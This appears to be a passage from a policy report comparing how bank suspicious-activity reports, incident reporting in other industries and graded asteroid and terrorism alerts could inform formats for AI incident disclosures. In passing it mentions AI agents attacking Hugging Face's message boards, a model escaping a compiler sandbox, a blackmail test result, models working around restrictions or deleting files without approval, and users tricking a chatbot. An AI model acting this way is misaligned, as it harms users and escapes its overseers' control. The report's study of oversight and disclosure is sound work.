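| Fiscal year | Suspicious-activity reports | Currency transaction reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.3 million | 20.6 million |
| 2023 | 4.6 million | 20.9 million |
| 2024 | 4.7 million | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 4.8 million | 21.5 million |

Few suspicious-activity reports (SARs) lead directly to an investigation. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* draws on 19 large banks' accounts of their work in 2017. The banks reviewed about 16 million internal alerts and filed 640,000 SARs. At the median bank that kept records, 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. That figure probably understates how often investigators use SARs, because they can use one without contacting the bank that filed it, and the institute represents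 banks that want lighter rules. Even so, BuzzFeed News's sources said that most SARs go unread.

The tax service's criminal investigators provide better data. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with a report from a bank or other business, usually a SAR. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that this amounts to about 275 cases. That estimate excludes all other agencies and seems to count only cases that began with a SAR. Including the rest of the 11.7% would raise it to a little over 300.

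The usual reply is that reports are valuable later, when an investigator searches for a name. The main suspect was already linked to at least one report in 88.6% of the tax investigations opened that year. Government users searched the database 63.9 million times, and the FBI could link 38.8% of its active investigations of complex financial crime to reports. Most users in a FinCEN survey called the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that the survey's low response rate may make the results less useful.

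Anthony accepts that stored reports help investigators but argues that their usefulness undermines the case for collecting them. The law requires banks to report customers because crimes would otherwise go unnoticed. If investigators mostly consult the reports once they already have a suspect, they could get a warrant for the bank's records instead. Anthony also recounts a former FinCEN director's story that the FBI used the data much like a phone book, to look up a suspect's verified name and address.

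Both sides are partly right, because the database is used both to alert investigators to possible crimes and to keep records they can search later. Needless reports make the alerts less informative, but apart from the loss of privacy, they do little harm to records that investigators search by name. AI incident reports could also serve both purposes. An official investigating the attack on Hugging Face would have wanted to search for earlier cases of agents misusing message boards, including ones that had seemed trivial at the time.

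Banks seldom learn which of their reports were useful. In 2022, FinCEN told Congress's auditors that it couldn't provide comprehensive data because it wasn't sure how other agencies used suspicious-activity reports (Baumann 2022, *GAO*). Without that feedback, a bank that wanted to file fewer needless reports would have trouble knowing which ones to drop.

### Recent changes to the US rules

The US government has started to ask banks for fewer low-value reports. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators clarified that a bank doesn't have to file a SAR just because a cash transaction is close to the $10,000 limit, or review a customer again after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued. FinCEN (2025) said the aim was to "de-prioritize low-value activity".

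In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader reform that would let banks focus on higher-risk customers and activities. FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, and the reform would require banking regulators to consult it before taking significant enforcement action (JD Supra, *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, 2026). If banks came to expect fewer penalties for minor misses, the effect would resemble Takáts's first remedy. However, the consulting firm K2 Integrity points out that the proposal doesn't change the requirements for SARs or currency reports.

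In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the department was considering higher dollar thresholds for both currency reports and suspicious-activity reports (SARs), according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). An analysis cited by GAO estimated that doubling the thresholds would have reduced currency reports by 65% in 2018 but SARs by only 21%.

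A higher threshold removes reports about small sums, which aren't always the least important. The IRS says nearly half of its criminal investigations involve a main suspect with a currency report below $20,000. The government is also still adding to what it wants banks to notice. In June 2026 the Treasury expanded its guidance to cover risks linked to immigration (Dallas Sun, *US widens bank reporting rules tied to immigration efforts*). The April proposal was still not final by late October, and *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

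### Incident reporting in nine industries

Other industries have tried different ways to get useful reports without getting more than they can review. Wei and Heim compared nine of these industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare.

Most incident-reporting systems require reports only of serious events, usually deaths, serious injuries and other severe harm, and collect near misses through voluntary schemes. The voluntary reports can far outnumber the compulsory ones. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

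A vague threshold gives companies room to avoid reporting. When American rules didn't specify which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied. Precise wording can also leave gaps. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

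Confidentiality matters most when people are reporting their own mistakes. Pilots and other aviation workers can report to a scheme run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes their names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the railroad regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Promising confidentiality was evidently not enough to win over the railroads; the aviation regulator had also involved its industry early in the design.

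How the receiver responds affects whether people keep reporting. NASA regularly sends hazard warnings back to the aviation industry, so people who report can see a result, which banks rarely can. In nuclear power, national systems sort incidents and pass on to the international system only those that other countries could learn from. American cybersecurity reporting lacks such coordination, and 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 requirements, some of them duplicates.

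Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn about hazards and punish companies for them, because people who fear a fine don't volunteer information. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining compulsory reports of AI incidents from companies with voluntary ones and reports from the public, since each kind misses incidents that another would catch.

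### The incentives of AI developers

Takáts treats banks as honest informants because the crimes they report are mostly other people's. An AI developer, however, reports incidents involving its own models, and a report may lead to an investigation or a lawsuit, so the developer has a reason to under-report.

California's SB 53 does little to offset that reason. Even at the maximum penalty of $1 million, a developer that saw a 5% chance of getting caught would expect to pay only $50,000 for hiding an incident, which is far too little to change the behaviour of a company worth hundreds of billions. The reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that doesn't look has nothing to report, like a bank in the model that saves money by not checking transactions. The law gave OpenAI little reason to turn on its monitoring during the tests that led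 to the Hugging Face attack, though nobody has shown that OpenAI left it off to avoid a reporting duty.

Lower fines or a fee for each report would make under-reporting worse. Limited protection from punishment for developers that report promptly, as in aviation, would suit the problem better, provided that independent inspectors also looked for incidents developers had missed or hidden. If California lowered its threshold and sharply raised its penalties, developers might start to report defensively, and Takáts's remedies would then become relevant.

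Published system cards create the opposite incentive. A developer can include a minor finding in one paragraph, but could look dishonest if it omits one that later comes out. Anthropic's habit of reporting small incidents is consistent with defensive reporting, but also with a sincere wish to be open. Either way, the effect on a reader with an hour to spare is much the same as on the office that can examine ten reports. The loss is smaller, though, because a card can explain how serious each finding is, and a report in Takáts's model can't.

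Developers may also prefer to report findings that flatter them. A model that can break into computer systems is dangerous, but it is also impressive, and customers may want one. But that preference can't explain disclosures such as Anthropic's report that Fable 5 had got worse in some conversations about suicide.

Outside inspectors could find out which incentive is strongest by comparing a random sample of a developer's internal records with what the developer reported. If serious incidents were missing from the reports, the state would have reason to raise penalties or require more frequent inspections. If only the dull ones were missing, it could specify more precisely which findings developers must include.

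## Graded public alerts for asteroids and terrorism

An office that can examine only ten reports would do far better if someone reliable had already marked the serious ones. Some public warnings include a grade for this purpose. Astronomers have rated threatening asteroids from 0 to 10 since 1999, and the US government rated the threat of terrorism by colour from 2002 to 2011.

Only two asteroids have reached level 3 or higher on the asteroid alert scale, and astronomers lowered both ratings once new measurements allowed it. By contrast, the national terrorism rating never fell below its middle level, and by 2009 an official review found the public indifferent to it at best.

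### How the Torino scale works

The Torino scale rates an asteroid or comet by both its chance of hitting Earth and the energy of the impact. The table condenses the current wording from NASA's page *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*.

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Almost no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do much damage |
| 1 | Green | A routine discovery that gives the public no cause for concern |
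| 2–4 | Yellow | Astronomers should pay attention. Levels 3 and 4 mean at least a 1% chance of local or regional destruction |
| 5–7 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of regional or global catastrophe |
| 8–10 | Red | A certain collision, with local, regional or global effects |

At levels 3 and 4, the public and officials should pay attention only if the object will arrive within ten years.

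Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at MIT, had been working on such a scale since the early 1990s, but it won official backing only after two embarrassing scares. In March 1998 the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations from around the world, announced that it couldn't rule out a collision with asteroid 1997 XF11 in 2028. Perozzi (2016), in *The Near-Earth Asteroid Risk Communication Days Report*, describes the "media storm" that followed. According to *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (D'Abramo, 2010), the center's calculation was wrong even on the data it had. Astronomers then announced and quickly retracted a warning about another asteroid, 1999 AN10, according to the European Space Agency. A workshop in Turin (Torino in Italian) adopted Binzel's scale in June 1999.

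The wording of the first Torino Scale caused some alarm. It described level 1 as "events meriting careful monitoring". Astronomers meant that they should keep tracking the object, but Binzel said in *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (Rayl, 2005) that the public took the phrase to mean scientists were worried.

A second scale, the Palermo scale, added to the confusion. It is a technical measure that compares an asteroid's threat with the usual risk from objects of its size. In July 2002, many news outlets reported that asteroid 2002 NT7 might hit Earth, although it was near the boundary between levels 0 and 1 on the Torino scale. It was also the first object to get a positive Palermo score, but that scale was only a year old. In *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, Mulligan and Chapman liken the excitement to calling a plane crash in 2001 the worst transport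 disaster of the century. New observations ruled out the impact within days.

Astronomers announced new wording for the Torino asteroid hazard scale in April 2005 but kept the calculations the same. Level 1 became a "routine discovery", and levels 2 to 4 went from "meriting concern" to meriting attention by astronomers. The new text also emphasizes that further observations will most likely reduce the rating to 0. Binzel had complained that reporters treated such reductions as corrections of a mistake. People who have read the new wording should expect a reduction, so they have less reason to think that astronomers raised a false alarm.

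### Apophis and 2024 YR4

The asteroid Apophis reached level 4, still the highest rating ever given, in December 2004. Its estimated chance of hitting Earth in 2029 peaked at 2.7%. Within days, astronomers found older images of it and ruled out that impact, according to Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*. *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised* points out that few people heard about the danger because it arose over Christmas, so Apophis is weak evidence of how the public responds to such alerts.

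Asteroid 2024 YR4 was a better test. It was about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and could have hit Earth in December 2032, soon enough for level 3 to warrant public attention. Most of the figures below come from *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA.

| Date | Estimated chance of impact | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | 0 or 1, depending on who calculated it |
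| 28 January 2025 | At least 1% | 3 |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | 3 |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 24 February 2025 | 0.004% | 0 |

A rise and then a collapse in the estimated chance of impact is normal for an asteroid that is going to miss. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide and covers 1.3% of the line, so the chance of impact is 1.3%. Better measurements shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%, even though nothing about the asteroid has changed. When the line shrinks again and no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to zero.

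If astronomers estimate the odds well, about 97 of every 100 asteroids with a 3% chance of impact will miss. The sharp drop in the estimated chance in February was therefore not evidence that the warning had been wrong. Two weeks before the peak, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) predicted in its slides that the chance would probably fall below 0.1% but might exceed 20%.

Borzych calls the episode "generally a public relations success" and found most of the coverage factual. But one newspaper redrew a map of the possible impact sites to include countries that weren't at risk. NASA was reviewing its own work, and Scientific American described the public as "increasingly befuddled" by the changing odds. Neither source measured how worried people were or how they would respond to another alert.

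D'Abramo observed that asteroid announcements caused less concern over time, except when the asteroid was large and the impact probability alarmingly high. That would be recalibration, but D'Abramo offers no data on public opinion. In a survey experiment in the United States and Britain, reported in *Popular Impact*, Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023) found that people who trusted scientists had a more accurate idea of the risk, but they didn't test repeated alerts. Wier and McAleavy (2026), in *Preparedness Stakeholder Perception of Near-Earth Object Risk*, say that research on how people perceive the risk is limited, and will begin their own interviews in 2027.

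Asteroids reach level 1 on the scale two or three times a year, and NASA expects two new observatories to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current ones do. If level 1 ratings increased in proportion, there would be one about every two weeks. Few people need to hear about these ratings, but Stahl (2025), in *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)*, already worries that sensational headlines about harmless asteroids will leave people unprepared for a dangerous one.

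### Criticism of the asteroid scale

Some critics object to combining probability and damage in one number. Binzel himself concedes in *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000) that there is no perfect way to do it. According to David's *Asteroid Impact Threat*, a 2014 workshop of asteroid scientists, emergency managers and communication experts recommended a new scale that would leave out probability and describe the effects of an impact. Such a scale would help people know what to prepare for, but a remote possibility and a certain impact with the same effects would get the same rating, so the warning would need to give the odds separately.

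Mulligan and Chapman defend the single number because few people can read a two-dimensional chart. They also wanted the scale to include guidance on what each audience should do, and the 2005 wording partly corrected its failure to do so.

D'Abramo argues that the announced probability can mislead. Monitoring systems list hundreds of newly found asteroids a year that might hit Earth, and almost none will. D'Abramo put the chance that a listed asteroid the size of Apophis would hit at less than one in a million, compared with the announced 1 in 38. But D'Abramo's estimate averages over all listed asteroids of similar size, whatever their calculated odds, so it is a poor guide to the rare one that reaches 3%.

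### The Homeland Security colour code

The US government introduced its terrorism scale in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. Its five levels were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). Binzel had read that officials modelled it on the Torino scale but couldn't confirm this.

The national rating never dropped to green or blue, so yellow became the default, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The Department of Homeland Security's archived page *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) lists the rating as still yellow in November 2010, with orange for air travel.

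One reason was that officials had no clear procedure for changing the level. In a passage reproduced by Security Debrief, the task force that reviewed the system in 2009 called for criteria for issuing or changing an alert, and for staff to manage the work. Officials also risked blame if they lowered the level and an attack followed, but faced little criticism for leaving it at yellow unnecessarily. Astronomers have less of this problem because new measurements can show that an asteroid will miss, whereas nobody can show that no terrorist is planning an attack.

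Sullivan (2009) reported that the task force had 17 members from both parties, including mayors, governors and police executives. The task force found indifference to the system at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, as quoted in Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*. The members still saw value in an alert system and recommended reducing its five levels to three, according to *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009). They disagreed about whether to keep the colours.

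Even someone paying close attention would have learned little from a rating that stayed at yellow for years, so the indifference may not have been habituation. Critics had also accused the Bush administration of using the alerts for political purposes, which could have damaged trust regardless of how often the level changed. The code was more useful to police forces and government agencies, because a change of level triggered specific security measures.

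In April 2011 the government replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Its alerts describe a particular threat, advise people what to do and expire on a set date unless officials renew them, so warnings no longer continue by default. But officials can still renew them out of caution, and in December 2015 the department added bulletins about general threats, which brought back some of the vagueness of the colours.

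### What a label is worth

A good label can help readers find serious reports. Suppose four of 100 reports are serious, and someone marks 75% of those four and 10% of the other 96 as high. That makes 3 + 9.6 = 12.6 marked reports, about 24% of them serious. A reader who examines ten marked reports will find about 2.4 serious ones on average, six times the 0.4 that the office in the banking example found by choosing at random.

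The gain from labeling reports by severity depends on who applies the label. If the people writing the reports benefit from a low label, they might mark only 5% of the serious ones as high while still marking 10% of the minor ones, so a high label would make a report less likely to be serious. If they instead mark everything high to protect themselves, the label won't help readers tell serious reports from minor ones.

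| Who or what gets a high label | Reports marked high | Share of those that are serious | Serious reports found in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of serious reports, 10% of the rest | 12.6 | 24% | 2.4 |
| 5% of serious reports, 10% of the rest | 9.8 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Every report | 100 | 4% | 0.4 |

Marking everything high returns the reader to chance. Biased labels are worse, because they steer the reader away from the serious reports.

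Even the good label misses one of the four serious reports, and a reader who opens only marked reports will never find it. Using one of the ten examinations to check a random unmarked report would lower the average number of serious reports found from 2.4 to about 2.2. Over many rounds, those checks would show whether the labels had become unreliable.

### Conditions for an AI scale

Schemes for classifying AI incidents already exist. To help readers decide which disclosures need a response, a scale would also require an agreed measure of severity, someone other than the developer to assign the rating, and a rule for lowering it.

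Severity is easier to define for asteroids than for AI incidents, because astronomers can calculate both the probability and the energy of an impact. The damage an AI incident did may not match the danger it revealed. A scale based on damage would rate the attack on Hugging Face low, while one based on what it revealed about loss of control might rate it near the top. The scale's designers would have to choose between these measures or publish two ratings. They could also state, for each level, whether customers, regulators or the public should respond, as the 2005 wording does for asteroids.

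An independent rating matters because a developer selling a model benefits from a low rating. Anthropic may have been right to rate its model's compiler escape low in severity, but readers had to rely on the company's own account of the event. For the asteroid 2024 YR4, centres at NASA, at ESA and in Italy each calculated the odds of an impact from shared observations, and their estimates peaked at 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. Independent raters of AI incidents would need similar access to transcripts and logs, which developers now control.

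Having several raters can also create suspicion. After an earthquake in central Italy in 2016, the Italian geophysics institute gave its magnitude as 6.0 and the US Geological Survey as 6.2. People claimed online that the institute had lowered its figure so that the government could avoid paying compensation, which was supposedly due only for earthquakes of magnitude 6.1 or higher. According to Perozzi, the agencies had used different methods, and parliament had already removed the 6.1 threshold from the law. Raters of AI incidents could reduce such suspicion by publishing their methods before an incident occurs and explaining any disagreement.

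A *rule for lowering* the rating would keep the scale from getting stuck, as the colour code did. The asteroid network issues a notice when the chance of impact reaches 1% and another when it falls below 1%, according to its final notice on 2024 YR4 (IAWN, 2025). An AI rating could fall when outside tests show that a fix works, including in situations unlike those the developer trained the model on.

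Giving an AI alert only an end date would be dangerous, because a flaw in a model remains until someone fixes it, whereas a terrorism alert can reasonably lapse when the plot it describes is over. Lowering the rating because a year had passed without a disaster would repeat the reasoning that NASA's engineers applied to the damaged O-rings. Raters should instead have to review the evidence when the date arrives, and the old rating should stand until they do.

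## Formats proposed for AI disclosures

A severity rating helps readers decide which AI reports to open. Other proposals change the reports themselves by shortening them, showing results side by side, replacing counts with rates, or marking what is new. They address four problems: habituation, overload, loss of belief in the source, and *dilution*, in which minor items make serious ones hard to pick out, as unnecessary reports do in banking.

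Of these proposals, only the short summary has been tested in a controlled experiment with readers, who did better with it than with a full report. But they used it only once, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last over a long series of summaries. A developer could also follow any of these formats exactly and still tell readers very little.

### One-page summaries

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a one-page summary of an AI system's benefits, risks, data and models. It uses plain language, lists each risk next to the measures against it, and links to the full report.

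Researchers tested the card online with 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who resembled the population in age, sex and race. Each participant read about two fictional supermarket systems, one that takes payment by recognizing customers' faces and one that reads number plates in the car park. Participants read the card for one system and a full report for the other, and after each they wrote an email for or against the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

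| Group | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

People using the card finished 17% to 25% sooner and wrote better emails. Part of the improvement in the emails may come from the scoring, which rewarded covering risks, data, benefits and mitigations. The card has a section on each, so a writer who worked down the page would have scored well.

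The card is a remedy for overload, but the experiment was an easy test of it. The full report covered the same content in more words, so the card left out no serious findings. Reducing a 319-page system card to one page would mean omitting nearly everything, and readers might not notice if the AI developer omitted the wrong things. One participant, a software developer, suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture".

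The experiment also can't show the effect of repetition, because each participant used a single card in a single session. Regular readers might learn to find the line they need faster, or they might stop reading a page that always looks the same, just as the students in the phone-app experiment stopped reading an unchanging warning.

A developer could fill in such a card with generic risks and safeguards. Because a safeguard appears next to every risk, the card would look reassuring whether or not the safeguards worked.

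### Results beside other results

A test score is hard to judge without seeing how other models scored or whether anyone else got the same result. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues built a website that collects about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from 30 organizations. Readers can look up a model to see who has tested it and on what, or look up a test to compare the models tested on it.

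The site also traces each score to its origin. A claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH", for example, turns out to mean its accuracy on the advanced questions in one version of that test, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. The site then shows:

- whether anyone has published the settings needed to repeat the test;
- how fully the test itself is documented;
- whether the developer or an outsider reported the score;
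- whether scores from different sources or set-ups differ by more than 5%.

Officials can read this in plain sentences, while researchers can switch to a view that lists the missing settings.

Organizations can report very different scores for the same model on the same test. Scores from three organizations for GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, one organization reported 20.9% and another 61.8%. A reader who saw only one of these scores would not know that the results differed.

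This format mainly addresses loss of belief, because a reader who distrusts a developer can look for an outsider's result. But only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and test on the site, so there is usually no outsider's result to find. The site also covers standard tests that many groups can run, whereas developers' most alarming findings often come from tests they built themselves. On the day Anthropic published the 84% figure from its Claude Opus 4 blackmail test, readers would have had no outsider's score to compare it with.

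Reuel and colleagues propose a format that shows omissions but gives no grades, so a developer can leave out awkward details with little consequence. One more omission would hardly stand out, since 96.5% of results lack at least one setting needed to repeat them. Readers can easily ignore a warning that appears on nearly every result, as they can with Proposition 65 labels.

### Rates in place of counts

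The number of reported AI incidents can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it or because journalists have become more interested. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, try to separate these causes with methods that health agencies use to track diseases:

1. They estimate how many recent incidents nobody has reported yet, based on past delays.
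2. They divide the number of incidents by a measure of use, such as miles driven.
3. They adjust for public attention, measured by Google searches.

Experts then place that kind of incident in one of six phases, which range from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control.

The main example is self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report both collisions and miles driven. From 2014 to early 2025, the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news stories, recorded 75 incidents involving such cars. In the four years with mileage data, the monthly number of incidents stayed roughly level while the number per million miles fell. But the fall wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it could be due to chance.

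The researchers did not correct the car data for public attention because they judged that surges of news coverage were too brief to distort it. They did correct for it in a second study, on deepfakes. The raw number of deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but the corrected figures had already jumped in March 2022. This correction could hide real harm, since people search for a subject more when it harms more of them.

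They also compared the news-based record of car incidents with California's official collision reports and found a correlation of only 0.12. When the researchers used each record to assign a phase to every month, the results agreed 15% of the time, barely better than the 10% expected by chance. This is why they want experts to decide the phase. It also suggests that news-based records may be unreliable for other kinds of AI incident, where news stories are often the only record.

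*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler comparison between two periods. An analyst defines the harm and the people or systems exposed to it, then estimates how the harm and the exposure have changed.

| Label | Harm per use | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or steady |
| Mitigating | Falling or steady | Rising |
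| Concentrating | Rising or steady | Falling |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or steady |

If the data are too weak to tell, the analyst labels the trend "unclassifiable".

Self-driving cars show why the division matters. Companies reported 537 crashes to the federal road safety agency in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The researchers estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, which gives these rates per million miles:

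2024: 537 / 57 ≈ 9.4

2025: 1,021 / 187 ≈ 5.5

The number of crashes nearly doubled, but the crash rate fell by about 42%. A headline about the doubling would be accurate but would mislead most readers about how safe each journey was.

Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk, in fields such as banking, government and research. Many relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches, and said they couldn't reliably tell from these whether a particular kind of incident was becoming more common or more harmful. In the published table for the accompanying survey, 23 of 44 respondents rated knowing which harms were increasing as easy or very easy, but the text describes it as one of the tasks they found hardest. The table's labels may be reversed.

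Reporting incidents as rates addresses both dilution and loss of belief. A rate condenses hundreds of stories into one figure, and it keeps a growing number of reports from suggesting a growing danger that never arrives. But a developer can make almost any rate look tiny by choosing a large enough denominator. Suppose a model deletes files without approval 50 times in 10 million outputs, a rate of 0.0005%. If only 2,000 of those outputs involved a deletion that needed approval, the model broke the rule 2.5% of the time. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That rate may have the same problem, because many of those outputs probably involved no restriction that stood in the model's way.

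The classification can also mislead. An analyst who defines a harm very narrowly may find too few cases to classify, and a company could present "unclassifiable" as if it meant "no known problem".

### Marked changes

Most large AI developers publish a *safety framework*, which sets out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers announce changes to the commitments in these frameworks. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, one commitment at a time. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or what the developer must do when a model crosses that threshold.

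Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a change log or blog post. Developers had published one for eight of the 12 pairs, which contained 392 material changes. The other four pairs came from xAI, which published none.

| What the account revealed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment or type of commitment that changed, and the direction | 140 | 36% |
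| The commitment or type of commitment, but not how it changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

By Zhu's strict standard, which combines the last two rows, 64% of the changes were silent. By the lenient standard, 30% were.

Across all 12 pairs, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Where developers had published an account, 70% of these changes were silent by the strict standard, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for instance, had a threshold for AI that speeds up research and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. It replaced this with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

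The 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure. AI models did much of the classifying, and they mostly agreed on whether an account mentioned a change at all but often disagreed on whether it gave enough detail. Zhu settled the disagreements, and no second person independently checked the results. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. The results concern frameworks, so the rate for system cards could be quite different.

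A *redline*, which marks every insertion and deletion, would help readers who have grown used to a document's text. Investors have missed important news in company reports when only a few words changed. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven framework revisions, but not for the largest, which contained 86 material changes. Zhu checked one redlined revision in full and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries omitted two.

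A redline shows every change but not which ones matter. A developer could reword every paragraph and leave readers to find one weakened promise among hundreds of marks. A written change log can omit too much detail, since one line about "less prescriptive" safeguards could cover a dozen changes. Neither format helps if the developer replaces the file without announcing it. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had changed the text without giving it a new version label, and two of those changes were material.

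Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, give a sample change log for system cards. In their invented case, users trick a health chatbot into giving dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The log records:

- the new version number and its date;
- the type of change;
- a hazard number, ASH-2025-0142, so that readers can follow the same problem from version to version;
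- a summary of the fix and the parts of the system it affects;
- a link to the incident report.

The sample also shows that readers may learn little from a properly completed log. The sample labels the change "minor", so a customer who checked only major changes would not learn about the dangerous advice. The link leads to an internal report that outsiders can't read. The summary mentions stronger safeguards but doesn't give the failure rate before or after the fix, so readers can't tell whether it worked.

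A useful log for a system card would have to list fixes, results that got worse, tests that the developer dropped or now measures differently, and the old and new wording of any risk rating. For Anthropic, that would include the higher rating of alignment risk and the new method of measuring whether models recognize that they are being tested.

### A finding rewritten

Developers regularly report how their models respond to people who mention suicide or self-harm. Readers of a vague system card might learn only that the new model handles such conversations better than the last one. The table shows that finding rewritten with the main ideas from these proposals. The failure rates are Mengesha and colleagues' estimates from figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT in October 2025. The severity rating and the condition for release are invented.

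| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The model gives an undesired reply in a difficult conversation about suicide or self-harm |
| Previous rate | About 20% (GPT-5 as released in August 2025) |
| Current rate | About 8% (GPT-5 as updated in October 2025) |
| Test or real use | Test, using challenging conversations. The rate in real use is unknown, but about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent |
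| Severity | High, because one bad reply could contribute to a death |
| What was done | OpenAI updated the model |
| What would change the decision to release | A rate above 10%, or any statistically significant rise from the previous version |

The entry on what was done lacks detail, and a real card should explain what the developer changed in the model and why it expects the improvement to last. Still, the table lets a regular reader see at once that the problem has become less common, and the severity rating shows that each remaining failure is as serious as before.

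The number of users matters too, because a percentage alone doesn't show how many people are affected. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users in December 2025, and 0.15% of them is about 1.3 million people. If 8% of those people received an undesired reply, that would be about 100,000 people a week. The true number is probably lower, because the test used difficult conversations.

A developer could still manipulate the entry by switching to easier test conversations, but running the old and new models on the same conversations would prevent this. It could also set the limit at 10% after seeing a result of 8%, unless it had to publish the limit before the test. The entry should also give the number of conversations. With 1,000 for each model, a fall from 20% to 8% would be far too large to be chance, but a rise from 8% to 9% could easily be random.

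This format suits recurring findings, but not a serious event that has never happened before. For the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could have entered a previous rate of zero and a current rate of one attack in many thousands of test runs. Both figures might have been accurate, but the row would have looked less alarming than the one about self-harm. A developer should describe such an event in words above the table and state that it is the first of its kind.
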